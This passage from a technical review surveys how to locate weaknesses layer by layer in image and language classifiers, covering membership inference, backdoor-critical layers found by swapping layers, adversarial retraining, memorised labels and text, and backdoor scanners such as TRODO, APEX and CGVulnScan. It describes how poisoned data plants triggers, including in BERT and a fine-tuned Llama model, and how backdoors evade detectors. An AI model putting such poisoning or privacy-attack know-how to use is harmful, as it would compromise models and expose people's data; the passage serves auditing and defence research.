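Suppose $T$ is 1 and an image has a loss of 0.1 on the audited model. If models trained without that image have a loss of 0.1 half the time and 2 the other half, the ratio is 1.74. With even prior odds, the image has a 64% chance of being a member. If models trained without it always have a loss of 0.1, the ratio is 1 and the low loss is not evidence of membership. The best attack thus needs a different threshold for every record, which the attacker can estimate by training reference models. The simple loss attack that did badly in the tests by Carlini and colleagues used one threshold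 for all records, so its failure doesn't refute the argument. The success of gradients against DenseNet doesn't refute it either, because the output attack there didn't use reference models to estimate how hard each image was.

Suri, Zhang and Evans challenged the assumption about training in their 2024 paper *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?* The formula fits a process that adds equal random noise in every direction. Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, gets its randomness from which records are in each batch, so the noise is larger in some directions than in others. They show that the best attack on models trained this way does need the weights. Their attack uses gradients and the inverse of the loss's Hessian. The exact calculation takes a lot of computation, since the Hessian of a network with a million weights has a trillion entries.

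Even if the weights reveal more than the loss, the extra information may not divide neatly between layers. Imagine a network with one weight in each of two layers and the Hessian

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad H^{-1} = \frac{1}{3}\begin{pmatrix} 2 & -1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If a record's gradient is $(1, 0)$, the gradient involves only the first layer. Multiplying it by $H^{-1}$ gives $(2/3, -1/3)$, which involves both layers. An auditor who looked at each layer separately would miss this connection between them.

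Whoever is right about the loss, a low activation score can reflect how hard the information is to extract rather than how much is there. In a plain chain of layers, each layer's activation is a fixed function of the one before. An attack classifier that contained a copy of the remaining layers could therefore compute the network's output from an early activation and do at least as well as an attack on the output. In the shopping-record network, the attack scored 55.12% on the second-to-last layer and 90.10% on the last. With a copy of the last layer, the attack on the second-to-last layer would score at least 90.10% too.

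Layer scores are still useful for deciding what to expose. If a hospital plans to share a model's intermediate activations but keep the later layers secret, it should run its attacks on the activations that customers will see. Finding where the network has stored particular training records requires different experiments, which reset or retrain the layers.

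## Experiments that replace, retrain or reset layers

Attack scores and activation statistics show what an observer can read at a layer, but the layer may only be passing on a signal from earlier layers. To find out whether a weakness depends on a layer's own weights, an experimenter has to change those weights and measure the weakness again. In the digit classifier with the altered conv1, fc1 had the largest signal, but replacing fc1 left the backdoor working.

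Such experiments can test whether a layer is necessary for a weakness, sufficient for it, or both. The layer is necessary if replacing it with a sound version removes the weakness, and sufficient if putting it into a sound network creates the weakness. The altered conv1 is both, because the attacker changed nothing else.

If the attacker changes two layers, a layer can be necessary for the backdoor without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary. Suppose the trigger's signal starts at strength 1, the clean versions of conv1 and fc1 leave it unchanged, and the altered versions each triple it. The signal is then 3 with one altered layer and 9 with both. If the network outputs the attacker's label whenever the signal exceeds 5, the backdoor needs both altered layers. If the threshold is 2, either altered layer is enough, so an auditor who replaced one layer at a time with its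 clean version would see the backdoor still work and might wrongly clear both.

A swap can also remove a backdoor by ruining the network, so the experimenter has to record accuracy on clean images as well.

### Swapping layers between a clean and a backdoored network

Layer substitution tests a backdoor in both directions. Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*, describe it for federated learning, where many participants train one model together without sharing their data. The procedure has three steps:

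1. Train a network on clean data until it stops improving, then train a copy of it further on data that contains the trigger. This gives a clean network and a backdoored one.
2. Replace one layer of the backdoored network with the same layer from the clean one, and record how far the attack success rate falls. Put the layer back and repeat with the next.
3. Copy layers from the backdoored network into the clean one, starting with the layer that caused the largest fall, until the clean network's attack success rate reaches a chosen fraction of the backdoored network's.

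The layers copied in the third step are the backdoor-critical layers. For example, a backdoored digit classifier might have an attack success rate of 96%. Replacing fc1 lowers the rate by 90 points, replacing fc2 lowers it by 10, and replacing any other layer barely changes it. With the fraction set at 0.8, the target is 76.8% (0.8 × 96%). If copying fc1 into the clean network gives a success rate of 60%, the procedure adds fc2. If the two layers together give 85%, the procedure stops, and both are critical.

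In a small five-layer network, Zhuang and colleagues found that replacing the weights of the first fully connected layer was the only swap that weakened the backdoor. Copying the backdoored network's weights for that layer into the clean network was enough to create the backdoor there.

In larger networks, the results were less tidy and depended on the trigger. In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, about 9% of layers were critical for a fixed pattern, while 17 layers (41%) were critical for a "dynamic" trigger produced by a generator network. Only three convolutional layers were critical for an Instagram-style filter. The final layer was critical for all three fixed patterns tested (a square, an apple and a watermark), but not for the filter. This is consistent with the finding by Fields and colleagues that filter triggers were difficult to detect from the final layer's weights.

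Which layers were critical also depended on the kind of network. In image classifiers, deeper layers were more likely to be critical, and the last layer often was. In the language classifiers BERT and DistilBERT, the critical layers included attention weights near the output and linear layers in various blocks, but not the final linear layer. So an auditor can't assume that a backdoor will be in the last layer, or at any other fixed depth.

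Moving the trigger around the image didn't change which layers were critical in a small network, and starting a ResNet18 from different random weights usually didn't either. Training settings had a larger effect. With a learning rate of 0.1, ResNet18 had five critical layers after 50 epochs, compared with ten at a rate of 0.01, out of 62 when a layer's weights and offsets are counted separately. The same attack can therefore depend on more or fewer layers, depending on how the attacker trains the network.

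The procedure can also mislabel layers. The third step uses the ranking from the second, which replaces only one layer at a time. If two layers are each sufficient, replacing either one alone causes no fall in the second step, so their positions in the ranking are arbitrary. The third step might then copy several harmless layers before it reaches one that works, and label them all critical. The procedure can also miss a critical layer. Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, repeat the measurement on a small convolutional network, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, and warn that a transplanted layer may fail because it receives unfamiliar inputs from the layers around it.

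The main obstacle for an auditor is getting a clean twin of the suspect network to take replacement layers from. Zhuang and colleagues had one because they made the backdoored network from it, but an auditor who has only the suspect model has no clean layers to swap in. Training a separate clean network with the same architecture won't help much, because the two networks' units won't match up and almost any swap would do damage. If the suspect model was fine-tuned from a public one, the public model may serve as the twin. But swapping in its layers also removes the legitimate fine-tuning, so a fall in attack success means little unless clean accuracy holds up. The auditor also needs a working trigger to measure attack success.

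Even with a twin, the result describes only the difference between two particular networks. The backdoor here came from extra training on a finished network. A network that learned its backdoor and its main task together might store the backdoor differently.

### Retraining blocks to resist adversarial inputs

Adversarial examples work on networks that nobody has tampered with, so no separate clean version can exist for comparison. The nearest substitute is an adversarially trained network. Siddiqui and Breuel (2021), in *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks*, used the contrast between ordinary and adversarially trained networks to test which parts of an image classifier determine its robustness.

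One study divided VGG and ResNet classifiers into six modules, at the points where the network shrinks the image. Starting with a conventionally trained network, it reset every module on one side of a chosen cut-off to random weights, then retrained those modules on adversarial images while the others stayed frozen. It also did the reverse, retraining part of an adversarially trained network on clean images. The first experiment shows which modules are enough to make a network robust when retrained on adversarial images, and the second shows which modules must keep their adversarial training for the network to stay robust.

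On CIFAR-10, adversarially retraining the early modules made the network robust, but adversarially retraining only the late ones did not. Conventionally retraining just the first two modules of an adversarially trained network removed its robustness but only marginally affected its clean accuracy, so the retraining had not simply broken the network.

A single cut-off can't test combinations such as the first and last modules together, so Siddiqui and Breuel also retrained ResNet-18 with every combination of modules. The median accuracy under attack fell whenever they left out the initial modules, and no mixture of early and late modules did better.

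They then moved the cut-off one layer at a time through ResNet-18. The first layer brought the largest gain, and the gains levelled off after about seven layers. Each of the early layers added something, so repairing just one would bring only part of the gain.

Later modules mattered more on Imagenette, which has ten classes, like CIFAR-10, but images 224 pixels wide instead of 32. On ImageNet, the middle modules also played a large part. Retraining that left out the first two modules still gave poor robustness, so those modules were still necessary, but they were no longer sufficient. Siddiqui and Breuel suggest that this is partly because most of the network's weights are in later modules. Their conclusion that retraining only the early layers is "both necessary and sufficient" is therefore too broad, unless "early" includes half the network.

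The ImageNet evidence is also more limited. It comes from one architecture, ResNet-50, and a faster form of adversarial training that takes a single attack step per image and limits the change to each pixel to 4/255 instead of 8/255. Any of these differences could have contributed to the shift.

In the same paper, Siddiqui and Breuel plotted the activations of clean and adversarial images after each of four modules of a conventionally trained ResNet-50. The two groups already differed after the first module and hardly overlapped after the fourth. An auditor who ranked layers by the size of such differences, as the Layer Vulnerability Score does, could easily pick the late ones, but retraining the late modules didn't help on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the early layers pass on features that later layers can't classify consistently, so the problem can't be repaired in the layers where the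 difference is most visible.

They also reset individual layers to their initial values without retraining. In conventionally trained networks, resetting early layers tended to make the network more robust, which they take as further evidence that the weakness lies in those layers. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from retraining, because a conventional network's accuracy under a strong attack is usually close to zero and can hardly fall further. Even a reset that broke the network could look like an improvement in robustness, since a network that gives every image the same label scores 10% on a balanced ten-class test set with or without an attack.

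These experiments are also of limited use for an audit because they describe how networks of a certain type usually behave. If every conventionally trained CIFAR-10 classifier needs its early layers retrained, an auditor can recommend that without measuring the particular model. To be useful in an audit, a layer statistic would have to predict where one model differs from others of its type, and the experiments did not test whether any statistic does this.

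### Robust-critical layers

Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on clean images. In *Improving Generalization of Adversarial Training via Robust Critical Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) hoped to recover some of that accuracy. They started with a robust network, looked for a layer that contributed little to its robustness, and fine-tuned only that layer on clean data.

Their measure, module robust criticality, is the most damage that a limited change to one layer's weights can do. Write $R(W_\ell)$ for the network's loss under attack when layer $\ell$ has weights $W_\ell$ and all other layers stay fixed. Then

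$$\mathrm{MRC}_\ell = \max_{\|\Delta\| \,\le\, \epsilon \|W_\ell\|} R(W_\ell + \Delta) - R(W_\ell).$$

They set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so a layer whose weights have a total length of 50 can move by at most 5. If the worst such move raises the loss under attack from 1.20 to 1.25, the layer scores 0.05 and is a good candidate for fine-tuning. If it raises the loss to 3.00, the layer scores 1.80 and is best left alone. Because the limit is proportional to the layer's own length, multiplying a whole layer by 10 doesn't change how critical it looks, though rescaling individual units still can.

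In a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, the least critical layer was a convolution in the second of the network's four groups of blocks. Fine-tuning any layer on clean images improved accuracy on new clean images, but only fine-tuning this one preserved robustness. Fine-tuning the most critical layer, a convolution in the last group, gave the worst trade-off between accuracy and robustness. The score therefore predicted the effect of fine-tuning both the least and most critical layers. Most layer statistics are never tested this way. Across several networks and datasets, Zhu and colleagues report accuracy gains of around 1.5% on both clean images and images with changes such as fog, with no loss of adversarial robustness.

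They prove that the score is an upper limit on how much fine-tuning within the same bound can increase the loss under attack. This follows from the definition, because the score measures the damage from the worst possible change within that bound. In practice, they estimate the worst change with ten rounds of optimisation, using adversarial images made for the original weights. Both shortcuts can miss damage, so the estimated score may be too low, and the guarantee applies only to the exact score.

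Siddiqui and Breuel found that early layers matter most for robustness, whereas here the most critical layer is a late one. The two results are compatible because the experiments measure different things: retraining shows which layers have to change to make a fragile network robust, while criticality shows where a small amount of damage hurts a robust network most. Damage to a late layer could have a large effect simply because everything passes through that layer on the way to the output. Measuring the same score on clean images would show how much of a layer's criticality is specific to attacks.

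Auditors who call a layer "critical for robustness" should therefore state which of these they mean. An engineer who assumed the late convolution caused the weakness and retrained only that layer would probably gain little robustness.

### Where image classifiers store memorised labels

The corresponding question for privacy is which layers store what a network has memorised about particular training records. Membership attacks succeed best on late layers, and earlier probing research also concluded that late layers memorise. In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) tested this belief by changing the layers.

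The researchers gave 10% of the training images random wrong labels, which a network could learn only by memorising them. For example, a network that outputs "truck" for a picture of a frog labelled "truck" must have memorised the label, because nothing in the picture suggests a truck. They trained two sizes of ResNet and a small vision transformer on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, a dataset of house numbers.

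Their first experiment, gradient accounting, only observed training. It compared how strongly the correctly labelled and mislabelled images pushed on each layer's weights. The mislabelled images, although a tenth of the data, pushed about as hard as all the others together, and in nearly the opposite direction. But this was true in every layer, and none stood out as the place where the network learned the wrong labels.

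*Generalisation First, Memorisation Second?* (2024), a study of memorised labels in 12-layer language classifiers, warns that gradient sizes don't reliably identify the layers responsible for memorisation, so it also retrains and swaps layers. Swapping all 12 layers at once shows the largest error that any partial swap could be expected to cause, which gives researchers a reference point for judging whether one layer's effect is large or small.

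In their second experiment, layer rewinding, Maini and colleagues saved the network after every epoch. They then replaced one layer of the finished network with an earlier version of that layer and tested the network on the training images. Before the 30th epoch, the network predicted the assigned label for fewer than 20% of the mislabelled images, so a layer saved before then comes from a network that had memorised little. Putting such a layer into the finished network often did not reduce its accuracy on the memorised labels, and this was especially clear for the final layers.

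Rewinding some other layers did reduce memorisation. But these layers were also important for correctly labelled images, which suggests that they were important to the network in general. Their depth differed between the three architectures.

The third experiment deals with that problem by retraining the layer after resetting it. Maini and colleagues returned one layer to its initial random weights, froze the others, and trained the layer for up to 20 epochs on correctly labelled images only. For most layers, including the last few, the network still gave almost all the mislabelled images their wrong labels. The information needed to produce those labels must therefore have been in the other layers, and the reset layer was redundant.

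If the wrong labels survive retraining, the layer was not necessary for them. If they don't survive, the layer may have stored them, or the retraining may have found one of many good solutions that happens not to preserve them. When the fifth layer of the MNIST network was retrained, accuracy on the mislabelled images rose above 70%, then ended below 10%. Training had therefore passed through weights that preserved most of the memorised labels. The final accuracy alone would have suggested that the network stored those labels in this layer.

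An auditor who retrains a layer of a suspect model on clean data faces the same asymmetry. If the backdoor survives, it didn't need that layer, but its disappearance wouldn't show that it was located there.

Memorisation might still be confined to particular neurons, even if layers are too coarse a unit to show it. For each image, Maini and colleagues switched off neurons one at a time until the prediction changed, treating each channel in a convolutional layer as one neuron. At each step they chose the neuron that mattered most for that image and least for the rest of the training set. Changing the prediction took 5.1 neurons on average for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. These neurons were scattered over many layers, in much the same way for both groups.

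Maini and colleagues interpret this as memorisation confined to a few neurons. Another possible explanation is that the network's memorised answers are less robust, so removing almost any useful neurons changes them. The search measures how few neurons must be removed to lose a memorised label, which doesn't establish that five neurons are enough to store one.

Their most convincing result comes from deciding in advance where memorisation should go. In example-tied dropout, some neurons in each layer are always active during training, and the rest switch on only for particular images. After training, the researchers switch off this second group. These are the accuracies, in per cent, before and after they did so:

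| Dataset | Mislabelled images | Correctly labelled images | New test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.3 → 3.1 | 99.9 → 90.8 | 79.3 → 82.7 |
| MNIST | 100 → 0.1 | 100 → 99.2 | 99.0 → 99.3 |
| SVHN | 99.6 → 1.4 | 99.9 → 95.8 | 89.5 → 89.6 |

The network lost nearly all the memorised labels and did slightly better on new images. Most of the supposedly correct labels that it also lost belonged to images that were ambiguous, unusual or mislabelled in the original dataset. With ordinary dropout, which switches off neurons at random during training, the network still memorised 99.5% of the wrong labels on CIFAR-10. A developer could use the method to keep memorised records separable, but an auditor can't apply it to a finished model.

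These results need not conflict with the success of membership attacks on late layers, because the two kinds of experiment measure different things. Information stored in many layers can still be easiest to read near the output, where the network has combined it into an answer. Retraining the last layer because it leaks most may therefore leave the memorised records in place. Maini and colleagues similarly conclude that applying unlearning to specific layers may not make a network forget.

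The results for random labels conflict with those for backdoors, where a few layers were often enough. Zhuang and colleagues suggest that the tasks are different. Their networks had to link one trigger to one label, whereas the networks with random labels had to learn many unrelated exceptions, about 5,000 on CIFAR-10. This explanation is plausible, and it fits the finding that dynamic triggers have more critical layers. But neither study compared a backdoor with random wrong labels in the same network, so this remains a guess.

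### Memorised text in language models

Language models can memorise long passages word for word, including contact details and addresses. Researchers have proposed several ways of finding the neurons responsible, but usually nobody knows which neurons actually store the text, so the results are hard to check. Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, avoided this problem by inserting text into known neurons.

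They took 156 sentences defining things that became widely known in 2021, after the models' training data ended. For each sentence, they picked a small random share of the weights in the model's feed-forward layers and trained only those until the model could reproduce the sentence. They then tested whether each localisation method could identify the neurons attached to those weights.

All five methods did far better than random choice. The best, Hard Concrete, learns to keep as few neurons as possible while the model still produces the text. When the sentence was stored in 0.1% of the neurons and the method selected 0.5%, it found over 80% of the right ones in three of the four models. Most of the selected neurons were still wrong, because the method selected five times as many as there were to find.

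The second test used text that the models had memorised during their original training. Chang and colleagues switched off the neurons that each method named and checked whether the model could still complete the passage. They also checked the other memorised passages, which a precise method should leave alone. This table gives the loss in accuracy, in percentage points, after switching off 0.5% of neurons:

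| Method | GPT2-XL, target passage | GPT2-XL, other passages | Pythia-6.9B, target passage | Pythia-6.9B, other passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 57.1 | 4.8 | 57.7 | 14.7 |
| Slimming | 57.8 | 6.4 | 48.7 | 11.3 |
| Integrated gradients | 40.8 | 3.4 | 32.3 | 4.9 |
| Activations | 29.5 | 4.7 | 26.8 | 8.1 |
| Random neurons | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Ranking neurons by their activations, the method closest to an ordinary layer statistic, was the weakest of these apart from random choice. The methods that erased the most of the target passage also tended to do more damage to other passages. For example, removing the neurons for one postal address made GPT2-XL worse at other addresses, and there was similar overlap between poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. The method may have been imprecise, or the model may use the same neurons for related texts. If the model does share neurons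 this way, no method could remove one address cleanly by switching off neurons.

A fifth method, which measures the effect of removing each neuron separately, didn't come out best in either test, though it may seem the most direct. Chang and colleagues infer that the effects of removing single neurons don't reliably predict the effect of removing many at once. The same caution applies to experiments that swap one layer at a time, as in the example where either of two altered layers could keep the backdoor working.

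In GPT2-XL, switching off the top 0.1% of neurons in each of 47 layers removes about six per layer, or roughly 300 in total. Switching off 300 neurons in a single layer, or 4.7% of that layer, usually erased much less of the target passage. The first layer was an exception, but removing its neurons also badly damaged the other passages, which suggests that it does general processing. Like the wrongly labelled images, the memorised text seems to depend on many layers.

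Later work hasn't settled whether some depths matter more for memorisation. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) summarises evidence for both lower and higher layers. In some experiments, memorised passages produced larger gradients in the lower layers, and one attention head there was closely associated with memorisation. In others, switching off attention in the highest layers reduced word-for-word recall while preserving the model's performance. Both findings could hold if the lower layers detect the start of a familiar passage and the higher layers help generate the rest, since changing either would then disrupt recall.

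*Mitigating Memorization in Language Models* tests whether such methods can remove what they find. It applies the methods of Maini and colleagues and of Chang and colleagues, among others, to models that have memorised either noise or backdoors. Most earlier methods traded speed against effectiveness. The paper proposes five new ones and reports that one, Balanced Subnet, did better than the earlier methods on several measures.

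### Why the best layer to edit may be elsewhere

Hase and colleagues found a poor match between causal tracing and editing success, which matters to an auditor who hopes to repair a model where a memorised fact seems to be stored. The mismatch might have come from the kind of edit, since they were replacing one fact with another, so they tried other kinds. One lowered the probability of the original answer, which is closer to what a privacy repair needs. They also tried strengthening the correct answer, and making the model produce it when the question was garbled.

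Tracing results were still little help in deciding where to edit. Across all these tasks and four editing methods, adding the tracing result to the choice of layer explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. Tracing results matched editing success best on the garbled questions, which closely copy the conditions of causal tracing. Even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer would have worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

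One reason is that edits worked at so many layers. Hase and colleagues mainly used ROME, which changes one weight matrix. At every layer they tested except the last, it achieved on average more than 96% of the largest possible increase in the probability of the new answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model has built up in others. Suppose layers 10 to 14 together add 3 points to the score for "Paris". An edit that adds 10 points for "Rome" will outweigh this whether it is in layer 6 or layer 20, even though neither layer contributed to the score for "Paris".

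Hase and colleagues think causal tracing and model editing answer different questions, so tracing can correctly show where information travels without helping to choose a layer to edit. They tested short English facts in models of up to 6 billion parameters and caution that other kinds of knowledge and larger models may behave differently.

An override also creates a privacy problem that doesn't arise with ordinary corrections. If an edit to layer 20 stops a model from giving someone's address, the weights in layers 10 to 14 may still contain it. Users who see only the model's answers might be unable to get the address, but an attacker with the model file could look for it in the earlier layers' activations or undo the edit. To check such a repair, an auditor would have to repeat the privacy attack on the layers before the edit as well as on the output.

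## Studies and tools that score several weaknesses together

Combining a layer's results for adversarial sensitivity, backdoors and privacy leakage into one risk score can hide a serious problem. Suppose each result is measured in standard deviations above normal. A layer with results of 6, 0 and 0 and a layer with results of 2, 2 and 2 both average 2, although the first probably has one serious problem and the second may have none. A single score can represent all three weaknesses only if they tend to rise and fall together, and experiments on whole models suggest that they often don't.

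### Adversarial training and membership leakage

Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019), in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*, tested whether defending a network against adversarial examples makes membership inference easier. They measured the attacker's advantage, which is twice the amount by which the attack's accuracy exceeds 50%, so guessing scores 0% and a perfect attack scores 100%. On CIFAR-10, their best attack was 57.43% accurate against an ordinary network (an advantage of 14.86%) and 75.67% accurate against an adversarially trained one (an advantage of 51.34%). All six defences they tested increased leakage, and on a dataset of face photographs one of them multiplied the advantage by 4.5.

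Adversarial training trains a network to keep its answer the same when a training image is changed slightly, but this stability carries over poorly to new images. The CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 96.08% of altered training images but only 46.61% of altered test images. An attacker could therefore alter a record and guess that it was in the training set if the network still classified it correctly. Based on those two figures, this rule would be right about 74.7% of the time, nearly as often as the best attack.

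The amount of extra leakage depends on the training method and can differ greatly between networks that are almost equally robust. Another defence, which penalises differences between the outputs for clean and altered images, gave almost the same accuracy on altered test images (46.50%) but an advantage of only 34.16%. Song and colleagues reported the attack's average accuracy at the most favourable threshold, which doesn't show how many individuals an attacker could identify with confidence.

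Attackers can directly use the link between input sensitivity and privacy leakage. *Membership Inference Attacks via Adversarial Examples* (Jalalzai, Leluc and colleagues, 2022) measures leakage by estimating how much a model's output varies near its training records. This describes the whole model's behaviour around a record and does not show how much any layer contributes.

### Adversarial training and backdoors

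Weng, Lee and Wu (2020), in *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness*, found a similar conflict with backdoors. They added a small patch to some images of the target class and left the labels correct, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong. They then trained one network normally and another adversarially on the same data. These are the results, in per cent:

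| Dataset | Accuracy under PGD, standard | Accuracy under PGD, adversarial | Backdoor success, standard | Backdoor success, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 | 93.4 | 17.2 | 67.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 | 48.9 | 64.1 | 99.9 |
| ImageNet | 0.1 | 18.4 | 3.9 | 65.4 |

Weng and colleagues think that adversarial training makes a network rely on features that survive small changes to the image. A solid patch is such a feature, so the robust network learns it more readily. When NeurIPS accepted the paper in 2020, the meta-reviewer thought this narrower claim about features would be clearer than a general trade-off. Later work supports that caution. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) summarizes several studies as finding that models robust to certain adversarial attacks "may become more vulnerable" to backdoors. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* reports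 that the effect depends on the type and size of the changes used in training, and that common forms of adversarial training do protect against some trigger patterns.

Some other results from Weng and colleagues are a problem for any audit that infers backdoor risk from Lipschitz constants. Without adversarial training, Lipschitz regularisation, which discourages large constants, lowered backdoor success from 17.2% to 5.7% on MNIST but raised it from 64.1% to 75.6% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under PGD was 0% in all four cases, so the regularisation gave no measurable robustness on either dataset.

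These experiments measure how easily poisoned data can plant a backdoor during training. Whether a finished model contains a backdoor depends on whether anyone poisoned its training data, so robustness alone doesn't justify raising its backdoor score.

### Interactions measured with Amulet

In *AMULET*, Waheed, Duddu and Szyller (2025) present a software library for applying a defence against one risk and measuring its effect on others. In one experiment, they tested whether differentially private training also suppresses backdoors. They fine-tuned the language model Llama-3.2-3B to classify the sentiment of short texts. The trigger was the meaningless word "cf", inserted at a random position. The table shows the attack success rate (%) for different numbers of poisoned records out of 67,349. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy.

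| Poisoned records | No defence | Private, $\varepsilon = 8$ | Private, $\varepsilon = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 17.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.95 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

Private training limits each record's influence enough to suppress a backdoor planted with 67 records, but not one planted with 3,367, because the records' effects add up. A researcher would conclude that privacy and backdoor resistance go together if they tested only the second row, and that the two are unrelated if they tested only the last.

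Waheed and colleagues also looked at whether adversarial training helps an attacker infer people's race or sex from a model's outputs. On census records, the attack's accuracy rose by only about two percentage points. On face photographs, accuracy rose for race at some training settings and fell slightly for sex. They considered the results too inconsistent to settle the question.

Baseline tests by Waheed and colleagues show that vulnerability can differ widely between attacks, even on a single dataset. On CelebA, PGD reduced one network's accuracy from 91% to 10%, and a poisoned version gave the attacker's label to about 96% of triggered images. But they report that a well-trained CelebA model is not susceptible to their membership attack, so they had to deliberately overfit a network to demonstrate it. A combined score would have to reflect both the well-trained model's fragility and its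 privacy.

All of these are whole-model measurements. They can't show whether the weaknesses coincide within particular layers, though they give little reason to assume it.

### Using adversarial changes to find a backdoor

A test for one weakness can still be a useful way to find another. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, look for backdoors by attacking images that belong to none of the model's classes. A network should be unsure about such images. They expect a backdoor to distort the network so that small changes can easily make it confident. Their scanner, TRODO, works in four steps:

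1. Heavily distort some clean images, or images from an unrelated dataset, until they no longer resemble the training data.
2. Record the highest class probability the model gives each one.
3. Use PGD to raise that probability as far as possible within a fixed limit.
4. Average the increases and flag the model if the result is too high.

The limit is the size of change that raises a separate clean model's average confidence to 0.5. With ten classes, confidence should start at about 0.1, so the clean model's score is about 0.4. If the same limit raised a suspect model's confidence from 0.1 to 0.9, its score would be 0.8.

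On the team's own benchmark, in which half the models were clean, TRODO correctly classified 90.7% of models when each backdoor had a single target class. Its accuracy was 87.3% when the models were also adversarially trained. MM-BD, the most accurate older scanner on models without adversarial training, fell from 79.3% to 62.1%, so adversarial training seems to hide the traces that many detectors rely on.

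TRODO did less well on TrojAI's image classifiers, with accuracies between 61.3% and 86.2% over six rounds. K-Arm was more accurate in three of the five rounds for which Mirzaei and colleagues report both methods, although they say TRODO surpasses earlier methods by a large margin. TRODO had a clearer advantage in speed. In one round it took under two minutes per model, while K-Arm took 29.

Mirzaei and colleagues support TRODO with a proof that, for linear networks and an approximation of two-layer ones, adversarial sensitivity grows at least in proportion to the share of poisoned data and the size of the trigger. This fits the finding by Karayalçin and colleagues that adversarial changes can partly follow a trigger's direction. But TRODO uses only the model's output probabilities and gives one score per model, so it doesn't score individual layers.

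### Adding noise to activations

Ren, Luo and Li (2026), in *APEX*, disturb the network from the inside. They leave the input and weights alone, add random noise of size $\sigma$ after every activation function, and count which classes the network predicts over 1,000 runs. In a ReLU network, the final class scores then have the form

$$s(x) = \sigma u + e(x),$$

where $u$ depends on the weights and the noise but not on the image $x$, and $e(x)$ stays within a fixed bound however large $\sigma$ becomes. Suppose there are two classes, with $u = (1, 2)$ and $e(x) = (3, 0)$. If $\sigma$ is 1, the scores are 4 and 2, so the first class wins. If $\sigma$ is 10, they are 13 and 20, and the second class wins. With enough noise, the image no longer matters, and the predictions reflect only the network's own biases.

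Strong noise spread the predictions of clean networks over many classes, whereas in backdoored networks nearly all runs ended in the attacker's target class. This held for five kinds of backdoor and three combinations of architecture and dataset, but the effect was weaker in a vision transformer, where the predictions partly spread out again as the noise increased. Ren and colleagues report how concentrated the predictions were, but not how many backdoored models a detector would catch or how many clean ones it would flag.

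Ren and colleagues define an image's escape noise as the smallest $\sigma$ at which the network gives the image's predicted class in no more than half the runs. Memorised images tended to have lower escape noise than typical images. The same procedure therefore responds to two of the three weaknesses, although Ren and colleagues didn't test whether escape noise helps a membership attack.

They also added noise to one layer at a time in ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100. In the backdoored networks, predictions stayed concentrated on the target class whichever layer received the noise, so the test didn't identify a specific layer. This is expected, because noise added early passes through every later layer. If the last few layers are biased towards the target class, noise added anywhere before them can reveal that bias.

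The predictions became more spread out when the noise entered deeper layers, but that comparison depends on the scale of the network's activations. Adding 1 to the hidden activation changes the output of $3 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(2x)$ by 3, but changes the output of $0.3 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(20x)$, a rescaled copy that computes the same function, by only 0.3.

### CGVulnScan's combined scores

CGVulnScan comes closer to a combined layer-level audit, though it doesn't check for backdoors. *Static Vulnerability Analysis of Neural Network Computational Graphs* (Harishankar, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, describes the program. It reads a model's operations and weights without running the model on any data, which takes about 2.6 seconds per model. It gives each layer $i$ an adversarial score $r_i$, a privacy score $p_i$ and a score $n_i$ for numerical problems, such as errors from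 storing weights with less precision.

Four rules pass the scores through the network:

- The adversarial score grows with the spectral norm: $r_{i+1} = r_i \max(1, \|W_i\|_2)$.
- Batch normalisation, a step that rescales activations, multiplies the adversarial score by 1.25.
- A skip connection, which carries activations past $k$ layers, adds 2.5 to the privacy score if it is in the last 30% of the network: $p_i = p_{i-k} + 2.5$.
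- If a layer's numerical score is above a threshold, the layers it feeds each get at least 0.8 times that score.

The first rule resembles the Lipschitz product bound but treats any norm below 1 as 1. The adversarial score can't fall from one layer to the next, so the last layer always has the highest score or ties for it, and ranking layers by this score can't locate a weakness. The change also removes a useful property of the product, which stays the same when a ReLU network's layers are rescaled without changing its output. For example, if the score starts at 1, layer norms of 2, 3 and 5 give a final score of 30, while an equivalent network with norms of 0.1, 10 and 30 gets 300.

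The batch normalisation rule compounds, so fifty batch normalisation steps multiply the score by about 70,000, whatever the weights are. Engineers often merge batch normalisation into the preceding convolution before releasing a model, which leaves the outputs unchanged but removes the step that triggers the rule. The skip-connection rule depends only on the architecture, so it adds the same amount to the score of a network that has memorised its training data as to one of the same design that hasn't.

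Harishankar set the constants by hand, drawing on earlier studies of batch normalisation and skip connections, and has not tested how much the results depend on these constants. The paper reports 12 cases in which a numerical weakness raised the adversarial score further along, but none of the four rules passes numerical risk into that score, so it isn't clear how the program found these cases.

Harishankar ran CGVulnScan on three ImageNet classifiers and compared the results with a 40-step PGD attack on 500 images per model:

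| Model | Adversarial flags | Privacy flags | Lipschitz figure | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 3 | 13 | $3.93 \times 10^{21}$ | 24.1% |
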